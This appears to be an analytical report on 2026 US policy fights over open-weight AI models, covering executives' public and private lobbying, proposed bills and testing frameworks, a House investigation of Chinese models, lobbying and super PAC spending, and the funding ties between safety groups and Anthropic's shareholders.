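His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thought it did not matter whether such a government published its models, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army. He also worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks, which he thought open weights could make more likely. But he argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition,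 and said this had never been his goal.

This is a good argument against a ban, and close to one Lambert had made. The statement is also useful evidence because it is public and specific, so Anthropic would look dishonest if it asked for a ban now or were shown to have asked for one before. But a company can oppose a ban and still support measures that weaken its open competitors. Amodei called for three: tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models.

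#### Chip controls

Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. These measures would not affect anyone's right to publish weights. Meta and Mistral could carry on as before, perhaps with less competition for scarce chips. Moonshot and Alibaba would train weaker models or fewer of them, and customers everywhere would have fewer strong free models.

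Chip controls suit Amodei's stated aim well because they would hinder the development of a secret military model as much as a published one. They would also protect Anthropic's prices, so his support for them is weak evidence about his motives.

#### Action on distillation

The effect of a policy against distillation depends on its form. If the government only helps Anthropic identify and block fraudulent accounts, a developer that trains its models independently loses nothing. Sanctions on a company that used such accounts would harm that company and discourage Americans from working with it. The government could go further and treat any model trained on another company's outputs as stolen property. Hosts might then have to remove such models and every model built on them.

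That last version would worry American open-weight developers too. The web is full of chatbot-written text, so a developer might train on Claude's answers without having an Anthropic account. If developers had to prove where their data came from, a large company could hire people to keep the records, but a university group might decide not to publish. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that advocates of open models feared such restrictions even on independently developed models.

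Amodei did not say which policies he wanted. He agreed with the signatories of the July letter that governments should use targeted legal and commercial measures, which seems to rule out the broadest policies.

According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the laboratories have made a more specific request in Congress for protection from antitrust law, so that they can co-operate on security threats, including Chinese distillation. The protection could allow the largest closed developers to agree on whom to refuse as a customer, as well as to share details of fraudulent accounts, which seems harmless. The institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that companies claiming the protection must regularly publish capable open-weight models, after independent tests of their risks. This would give open developers something in return, and a company that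 wanted the protection only for security might accept the condition if the tests were good enough.

#### Mandatory testing

The tests would be similar to those in Amodei's June essay and would apply to open and closed models from any country. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, including open-weight ones.

A developer at Moonshot's level would face the problem that OpenAI had described to the NTIA in 2024. If the tests found a severe danger, it would have to make the weights safe even after fine-tuning or keep them private, whereas a closed developer could still offer supervised access. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training strategies that might make open models safer. If such methods work, open developers' disadvantage will shrink.

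He also wrote that testing would be effective only if it were global and even the Chinese government took part. He thought this might be possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. If China refuses, the United States has two unattractive options. It can forbid American businesses to use untested foreign models, a kind of ban Amodei thinks is useless against attackers. Or it can allow those models and test only American ones, which would require Meta, but not Moonshot, to pass a test before publishing a model.

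Amodei also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access to AI necessarily favours defenders. He thought someone might use a capable model to quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence against it would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions. Tests can show what a model can do, but they are less suited to showing whether attackers or defenders would benefit more once everybody has it.

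### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in private

The New York Times published the fullest account of the private lobbying, which The Decoder summarises in *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. More than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry told the Times that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had spent weeks debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models. Five of the sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' developers.

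The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would succeed, and organised a response through private messages and video calls. An earlier Times report, which The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* covers, said that OpenAI was lobbying privately for restrictions even though it had signed the July letter. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

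| Request | Who describes it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on open-source models, raised every three to five months by laboratories or their allies | A source close to the administration, speaking to Axios | One unnamed person |
| An end to open-source competition | Sacks, on X | A named accuser, with no particular request identified |
| Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models | Officials speaking to the New York Times | Unnamed people |
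| A national framework for evaluating new models and managing their risks | An OpenAI spokesperson, speaking to Axios | A public statement with few details |
| Chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory testing | Amodei | A signed public statement |

All these accounts could be accurate. "Restrictions" might mean the chip controls and penalties for distillation that Amodei requested openly. If so, the Times's sources add little to the public record about Anthropic. They would add much more if the companies had proposed the blacklist or the cloud ban, but The Decoder's summaries do not attribute those ideas to them. Documents from the meetings, such as briefing papers or emails, would help show which restrictions the companies sought.

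OpenAI's position is less clear than Anthropic's. Brockman told Axios that he had taken no part in talks with officials about a ban on Chinese models, but he spoke only for himself and only about bans. The OpenAI spokesperson said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". The company wanted open models to have a place within a national framework but did not explain how that would work, and such a framework could require anything from a short report to a licence.

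### The August framework

After the protests from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off and concentrated on making American models more competitive, according to the Times. In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which President Trump had ordered on 2 June. His order allowed the government up to 30 days of access to a model and explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

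The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that developers can submit closed models voluntarily, and that the text should not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. It is less clear whether officials would expect an American company to show them a powerful open model before releasing it.

In practice, the framework places more demands on OpenAI and Anthropic than on their open competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. The case therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's second requirement for entry-barrier capture, because policy did not move towards the closed developers'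 interests.

The Times's account suggests that lobbying by Nvidia and its allies helped change the administration's mind. This would be corrosive capture of the framework only if the public interest required stricter treatment of open models and the companies knowingly worked against that interest.

The government could also discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. In July a source familiar with its discussions described to Axios what was really happening as "slower and more durable", and mentioned procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and pressure on companies that used the models. Events in the autumn supported this account. In October a Department of Homeland Security order excluding DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies became public. On 1 October two members of Congress introduced the CHINA FIREWALL Act, which would bar Chinese open-weight models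 from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. A milder bill from September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Federal bills on testing and release

Some senators wanted powers that the August framework lacked. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on a draft bill by the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

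Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Nobody had published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear how the bill would treat open weights. It would cover only the most advanced models, which Reuters said Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had among American companies, so it would affect closed developers first. If an American company caught up by building an open model, the same power would affect it more severely, because it could not offer restricted access as a compromise. A Chinese company could ignore the order and publish from abroad. The senators left Washington for the election recess without passing a comprehensive AI bill.

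Under Anthropic's own draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian summary of reports by Reuters and Politico. The Commerce Department would also need a court order, which would be of little use once a model's weights were public, because a judge cannot recall the copies.

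In November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed something closer to the mandatory testing that Amodei wanted. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, developers could release the model anyway, which would help protect them from the long queue for approval that Sacks described.

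The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, focuses on disclosure and audits. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists duties that vary with the developer's size, including publishing information about models, planning for risks, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents. Companies that publish their weights can do most of this, although monitoring models after release is harder for them.

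The bill would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. The change may matter more to open-weight developers than to closed ones, which can refuse to sell a model in a state whose rules they dislike. Published weights reach every state at once, so an open-weight developer would probably have to meet the strictest state's rules.

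Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which strengthened her position for 2027, but any bill that Congress did not pass by early January would have to be reintroduced.

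### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the results of an investigation they had begun in April, well before K3 appeared (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Chinese models. The chairmen compared these models to Huawei equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

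Usage and price figures got much of the attention. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that open-weight models received 60 per cent of OpenRouter's American traffic in August, measured in tokens (fragments of text), and that most of these models were Chinese. If "most" also refers to tokens, Chinese models received between 30 and 60 per cent of that traffic.

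That figure covers only use through OpenRouter and may overstate the models' share of the whole American market. Many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy directly from those companies, and people who use a service for comparing models may care more than others about price. The committees said the data could also "drastically understate" how common the models are, because businesses that run open models on their own machines don't appear in OpenRouter's records.

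The committees also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, a company that processes 2 billion tokens a month would pay $30,000. At a thirtieth of that price, it would pay $1,000. The real saving will usually be smaller, since 30 is the maximum and a cheaper model may need more tokens for the same job. If it needs twice as many, the ratio falls to 15. The committees did not estimate what companies spend when they run a model themselves.

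These figures strengthen the evidence that closed developers had a motive to seek restrictions. The committees found that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance customers wanted. Without Chinese models, many customers would therefore have to pay a closed developer more or accept a weaker model.

The committees consulted frontier AI developers, which gave closed companies a chance to influence them. The committees also cited an unnamed American developer's report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST, a government institute, had called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports part of the developer's claim but not the comparison with Mythos.

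Uren thinks the committees were "a bit handwavy" about the security risks to companies that use Chinese models. The committees warned that ordinary tests might miss problems, which is true of any AI system. DoorDash told them that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the model's files. Such precautions reduce the risk from a badly behaved model, but they don't address the risk from criminals who download one.

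The committees made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The proposed contract ban could have wide effects, because a company that sells to the government might find it simpler to drop Chinese models everywhere than to keep separate systems.

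They also proposed a national initiative to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* quotes this proposal, which would in effect make some distillation legal. OpenAI and Anthropic, which accuse Chinese companies of secretly distilling their models, would have to let American competitors do it openly, or would at least face government pressure to do so. A committee working mainly for closed developers would hardly have suggested this. The measures against Chinese models would still help those developers, at least until the American alternatives arrived.

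Cursor told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", so political pressure can reduce their use without a ban. But SpaceX, which had bought Cursor in August, also had a commercial reason to replace Moonshot's models because it develops its own Grok models.

### Software companies and Nvidia in December

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in early December to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that benefits such as lower AI costs reach all sectors of industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The appeal shows that demand for open models extends beyond Nvidia and the start-ups, but it barely addresses the security worries that prompted the House investigation.

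Of Amodei's three measures, Congress had by then come closest to acting on chip controls, although alleged smuggling and anger over Nvidia's sales to China contributed much to that progress. On 16 November the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or accessing them remotely.

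Huang defended open models in a written statement when he appeared before a committee to answer questions about the alleged smuggling. He argued that all Americans should be free to build with AI, not just "a handful of companies". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* also quotes him as saying that both open and closed AI should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards". Amodei also supports testing, but he wants the law to require it before release. The passages quoted from Huang's statement leave open who would do the evaluating and whether a developer could publish a model that failed.

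## How the lobbying is paid for and organised

Huang and Amodei argued about open weights in public, and their companies also pay lobbyists to speak to officials privately. Executives and investors give money to election groups, companies join coalitions, and people move between government and the industry. All of these activities leave some public record, though the records are uneven.

### What the disclosure forms leave out

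Organisations that lobby the US federal government have to file a quarterly report listing their total lobbying spending, their lobbyists' names, the subjects they raised and the parts of government they contacted. The report doesn't have to break down spending by subject or state what the organisation wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns that a listed subject is not enough to tell support from opposition.

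Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls on their lobbying disclosure forms in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic wants the government to let fewer advanced chips reach China, while Nvidia wants to sell more there, but the forms don't show either company's position.

OpenAI's filing listed safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. This supports the report that laboratories have asked Congress for such protection, but the filing doesn't give the terms. The evidence on open weights is just as limited. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that companies were lobbying over rules on whether developers publish their models' parameters. The subject alone doesn't show what each company wants,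 since Meta and Anthropic could both lobby on it for opposite outcomes.

The quarterly totals also leave out campaign donations, grants to think tanks and much of the lobbying in state capitals, where most of the laws on frontier models have passed. An executive who lobbies only occasionally doesn't have to register.

### Who spends most

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Q3 is July to September. The 2023 figures come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) and, for OpenAI, PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Most of the 2026 figures come from two sources by the campaign-finance watchdog Issue One: its analysis *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and its first-quarter list, which the advocacy group Tech Oversight republished.

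| Company | Q3 2023 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.1 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google (Alphabet in 2026) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 | Usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | At least 2 |
| Nvidia | 0.64 in all of 2024 | Almost 5 in all of 2025 | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | At least 0.05 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.38 in all of 2023 | Just under 3 in all of 2025 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

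The third-quarter 2025 figures for Meta, Google and Microsoft come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and Anthropic's from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The annual totals for Nvidia and OpenAI come from Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. For the last column, UA.News gives only the usual level for Google and a minimum for Microsoft.

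Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $120,000 in the third quarter of that year. In the second quarter of 2025 it spent $790,000, more than the $620,000 that OpenAI's for-profit company reported and less than Anthropic's $910,000, according to Axios (2025). But the firm also lobbied on digital assets and money laundering, so its total is a poor measure of its spending on AI.

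Among the specialist AI companies, Nvidia and Anthropic spent almost the same amount on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent noticeably less. In *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, the Semafor reporter Gold (2026) put Meta's spending at $5.9 million, slightly more than the three companies combined. The ratio of Meta's spending to Anthropic's had fallen from as much as a hundred to one in the same quarter of 2023 to less than three to one.

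Meta lobbies on many issues besides open weights, so its lead in spending doesn't mean that open weights have the best-funded lobby. Issue One says, for instance, that the company tried to insert legal immunity into a bill on children's online safety. Anthropic has a narrower business, so a larger share of its budget probably goes to AI policy, but the filings can't confirm this.

#### Why the counts disagree

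*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the reporting arm of the Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) points out that the companies' own reports add up to only $5.79 million, and attributes the gap to accounting. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which also covers some state lobbying and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law.

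That explains why the companies' figures are hard to compare, but not why the total exceeds their sum. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, since the firms report them separately and a company's own total normally includes them. Infobae's figure for Nvidia's first nine months of 2026, $6.04 million, is also higher than the total of about $4.7 million in the company's reports. The trend is clear in either count, but a difference of a few hundred thousand dollars between two companies may not mean much.

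### What the lobbyists do

Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, by Issue One's count, or about two for every three members of Congress. Thirty-one of them came from outside firms that represented two or more of the six companies. A firm that works for both an open and a closed developer is unlikely to want an all-out fight between them, though it can still represent them on different issues.

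Much of the lobbying consists of explaining the technology to legislators. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist of the Business Software Alliance, said in 2024 that members of Congress wanted to be educated and that educating them was "the primary thing that we do" (ABC News, *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*). The alliance's members then included Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of SB 1047's sponsors, agreed that teaching is effective because it builds trust without asking a legislator to take sides on a bill.

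Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about this kind of agenda-setting, which both companies and safety groups do. It costs little, so the spending totals probably understate its influence. A few good briefings could matter more than many meetings on a bill whose terms Congress has already settled.

Companies also seek favour in ways that don't count as lobbying on disclosure forms. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for President Trump's White House ballroom, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the president's political action committee.

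### The election groups

Election spending is much larger than declared lobbying. American law lets a super PAC, a type of political committee, raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't co-ordinate with candidates. A super PAC must name its donors, but certain non-profit groups can pay for political advertising without naming theirs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that a small group of AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and such non-profits before the midterm elections. Tech Oversight puts the technology industry's payments to super PACs alone at more than $190 million.

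#### Leading the Future

The biggest group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. An associated non-profit, Build American AI, runs issue advertisements and can keep its donors secret.

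HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The main committee's election filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. Brockman and his wife also gave this group a combined $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The Brockmans' gift was nearly three times the roughly $9 million that OpenAI, where Brockman is president, declared in federal lobbying from 2023 to September 2026. They gave as individuals, however, and their gift doesn't prove that OpenAI directed the campaign.

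Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman have different interests in open weights, but both dislike strict state laws. Brockman is president of OpenAI, the best-known closed developer, and he is paying to elect legislators who would regulate less. This fits poorly with the theory that closed developers want heavy regulation to hold back open rivals.

#### Meta's groups and Public First Action

Issue One reports that Meta set up its own groups, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them. Both concentrate on state politics. That focus suits a company that publishes weights, since it can't keep a model out of a state with strict rules, but it would also suit a closed developer that wanted fewer rules.

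Anthropic backed the other side, announcing in February 2026 a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, was exaggerating when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. However, Leading the Future had raised more than six times the amount of Anthropic's gift by the end of 2025.

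Public First Action's candidates would mostly support laws like the RAISE Act, whose final version lets open developers publish their models. To show that Anthropic's gift was meant to use safety advocates to protect it from open competitors, a critic would need to find candidates or advertisements that promised limits on releasing open models. Public First Action is also a non-profit that can keep its donors' names private, which makes it harder to judge whose interests it serves.

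### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress in 2026. Think Big first spent $118,350 against him in late 2025, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The network's leaders accused him of promoting legislation that would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI. Groups tied to Public First Action advertised in his favour, so OpenAI's president and Anthropic had funded groups on opposite sides of the same Democratic primary.

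The dispute was over regulation in general. The original bill's ban on risky releases would have been hardest on open-weight developers, but it would also have applied to OpenAI. The network didn't present its campaign as a defence of open models.

Shortly after the first advertisements, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was considering a weaker version of the Act, and in December she signed one. The timing is poor evidence that the campaign changed her mind, because companies and trade groups had been lobbying against the bill for months and $118,350 is a small sum in New York politics.

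The campaign may have had more effect on other legislators. Suppose a state senator is unsure whether to sponsor an AI bill that few of her voters care about. If she thinks sponsoring it has a one-in-ten chance of provoking a million-dollar campaign against her, she may decide to work on something else. The election group has then influenced policy without spending anything on her race, and no filing will record it. This could count as corrosive capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, but proving it would require testimony from legislators who held back.

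### What the midterms showed

The AI industry's campaign spending was less visible by November. The two largest AI super PAC networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by the Intercept, a news site, summarised by HR NEWS. The Intercept attributed the retreat to public dislike of data centres and of AI itself. HR NEWS adds that the industry did defeat one of its chosen targets, and that polls showed voters were wary of AI but did not rank it among their main concerns.

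Buying influence is also cheaper in primaries, because fewer people vote in them and most districts are safe for one party in November. So the drop in spending might be partly strategic.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but this is very little evidence of how powerful AI money is, because the largest network supported candidates in both parties and the two networks spent little in the races that decided control of Congress. A better test will be whether members the networks supported vote for preemption in 2027, and whether those members held the same view before they got the money, since a group that gives to people who already agree with it can look influential without changing anyone's vote.

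### Standing coalitions

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the summer of 2023 to work on safety and engage with governments. The Forum told reporters it did not plan to lobby, according to Axios. It can still influence policy by agreeing on good practice, which legislators may later write into law. Meta, which had released open-weight models, joined in 2024 along with Amazon, which weakens any suspicion that the founders were designing standards only closed developers could meet.

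IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with about 50 companies, universities and other bodies to promote open development. Its academic members give it some support that doesn't depend on selling chips or cloud services. Meta now belongs to both coalitions, so even on paper they don't split into open and closed developers.

The American Innovators Network, which lobbies in state capitals, launched in 2025 with backing from the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Their money helps small companies get heard by lawmakers, but it may also lead the group to promote what investors want. For instance, an exemption from liability raises the value of a start-up's shares even if its founders didn't ask for one.

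The Little Tech Association is the group most relevant to open weights. It sent the letter that People's Daily praised in August. The letter dates from 22 July, two days before the industry letter that Huang shared, according to AI Central. Writing on behalf of 179 start-ups to Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, the Association said American companies needed foreign open-weight models to survive commercially, because they relied on them as a cheaper alternative to the leading closed models.

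That makes it useful evidence of demand. A start-up that would have to pay much more for every query knows what a ban would cost it and has no need to pretend its motive is patriotic. It is less useful as evidence about safety, because the start-ups would save the same money whether or not criminals could misuse the models.

Larger companies also had products to sell. AI Central reports that on 1 July Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, complained that closed developers' per-token pricing had "gone completely wrong". At about the same time, Palantir announced that it would build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for government agencies. Karp's complaint may be fair, but he was also promoting an alternative that his company planned to sell. He later signed the industry letter.

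### People who move between companies and government

David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan came to the Trump White House from venture capital, Krishnan from Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan was one of the officials whose departure revived proposals to restrict Chinese models. If he helped to block them, his work in government favoured companies like those his former firm invests in. But he might have opposed the restrictions even without that connection, and a president who wanted light regulation would be likely to appoint people who shared that view.

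People have also moved between government and closed developers or safety groups. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI and founded a safety non-profit before becoming the institute's head of AI safety. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on frontier regulation while at OpenAI, later joined Britain's AI Security Institute as a senior official. Amba Kak, a critic of the companies who helps lead the AI Now Institute, advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI under President Biden.

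Government needs people who understand AI systems, and many of those people have worked for the companies that build them. An official who hopes for a company job may avoid annoying a future employer, and one who came from a developer of closed models may treat monitoring users as the obvious way to keep a model safe. The second risk is a form of the cultural capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. A career history alone can't show that either has happened. Comparing an official's decisions with the advice of colleagues who had no ties to the industry would be more informative.

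Executives can also advise the government without leaving their companies. Issue One names Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang, Marc Andreessen and Larry Ellison of Oracle as appointees to a White House council on AI. Three of the four have been prominent defenders of open weights, and none works for OpenAI or Anthropic. If access to the president's advisers is a sign of influence, defenders of open models have at least as much influence as their opponents.

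### Where the alliances divide

On state laws and elections, the companies divide mainly by their attitude to regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president fund the same campaign despite having different interests in open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, but they disagreed over the strict bill in Massachusetts, and their money went to opposing sides in New York. Most of the disclosed election money supports lighter rules, which fits corrosive capture better than it fits a plan to shut out open competitors.

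Companies divide differently over Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly both sought restrictions on these models in private, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. This is closer to a split between open and closed developers, but Google doesn't fit, because its best models are closed and it would also gain if its customers lost access to cheap Chinese ones. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power, and customers who can no longer run Chinese models may need less of it. This may explain their position better than whether they publish their own weights.

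## Whether safety groups and evaluators are independent of the developers

Sacks's version of the capture charge depends on lobbying and election money, but also on the claim that the people who warn about AI, or test it, are working for companies that would gain from new rules. Critics support this claim mainly by tracing money from Anthropic's shareholders to safety groups.

A financial tie between a company and a group can reflect control, dependence or shared belief. A company controls a group if it can tell the group what to say. A group depends on a company if it would lose money, access or career prospects by displeasing the company, even if nobody gives orders. People at both may also share a belief, often one they held before any money changed hands. Emails with instructions would be evidence of control, and a grant that stopped after a critical report would be evidence of dependence.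 A chart of who funds whom is consistent with all three relationships, so it is little more than a reason to look further.

### Donors with Anthropic shares

The most important donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, according to an estimate in *Dustin Moskovitz* on Longterm Wiki, an unofficial database. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. It works with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-making organisation the couple co-founded.

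Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. According to Forbes reporting relayed in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated its worth at $500 million that November, and later put the stake at no more than 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so the stake could be worth up to $7.7 billion.

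Moskovitz said that the Anthropic shares were entirely in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not gone to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. The tax records neither confirm nor contradict these statements. Good Ventures' latest available filing reports $10.1 billion in assets, but it lists private investments under general headings and doesn't name Anthropic.

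Moskovitz can't keep the gain on shares he has given to a foundation, but the foundation still has more to give away if Anthropic does well. If a damning safety report cut the company's value by 5 per cent, a $7.7 billion holding would lose $385 million, more than the couple's estimated giving to AI safety up to 2024. The foundation is legally separate from Coefficient, but the conflict remains because the same couple founded both. Selling the shares would remove it, and that should become easier once Anthropic is listed on a stock exchange.

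Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. He funds grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. The fund's records list him as the source of particular grants, but they don't show how much Anthropic stock he still has.

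Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He helped run Open Philanthropy until 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the biographical page *Holden Karnofsky*. He had a conflict of interest for about two years after Anthropic's founding, whether or not it changed any grant, because he was helping to run the largest funder of AI safety while his wife was building one of the companies it worried about.

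### Money from Anthropic's staff

These holdings may soon matter less than the shares that Anthropic's founders and employees have promised to give away. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money. Anthropic itself recently contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Mowshowitz. At the May valuation, that stock would be worth about $48 billion, at least six times Moskovitz's stake.

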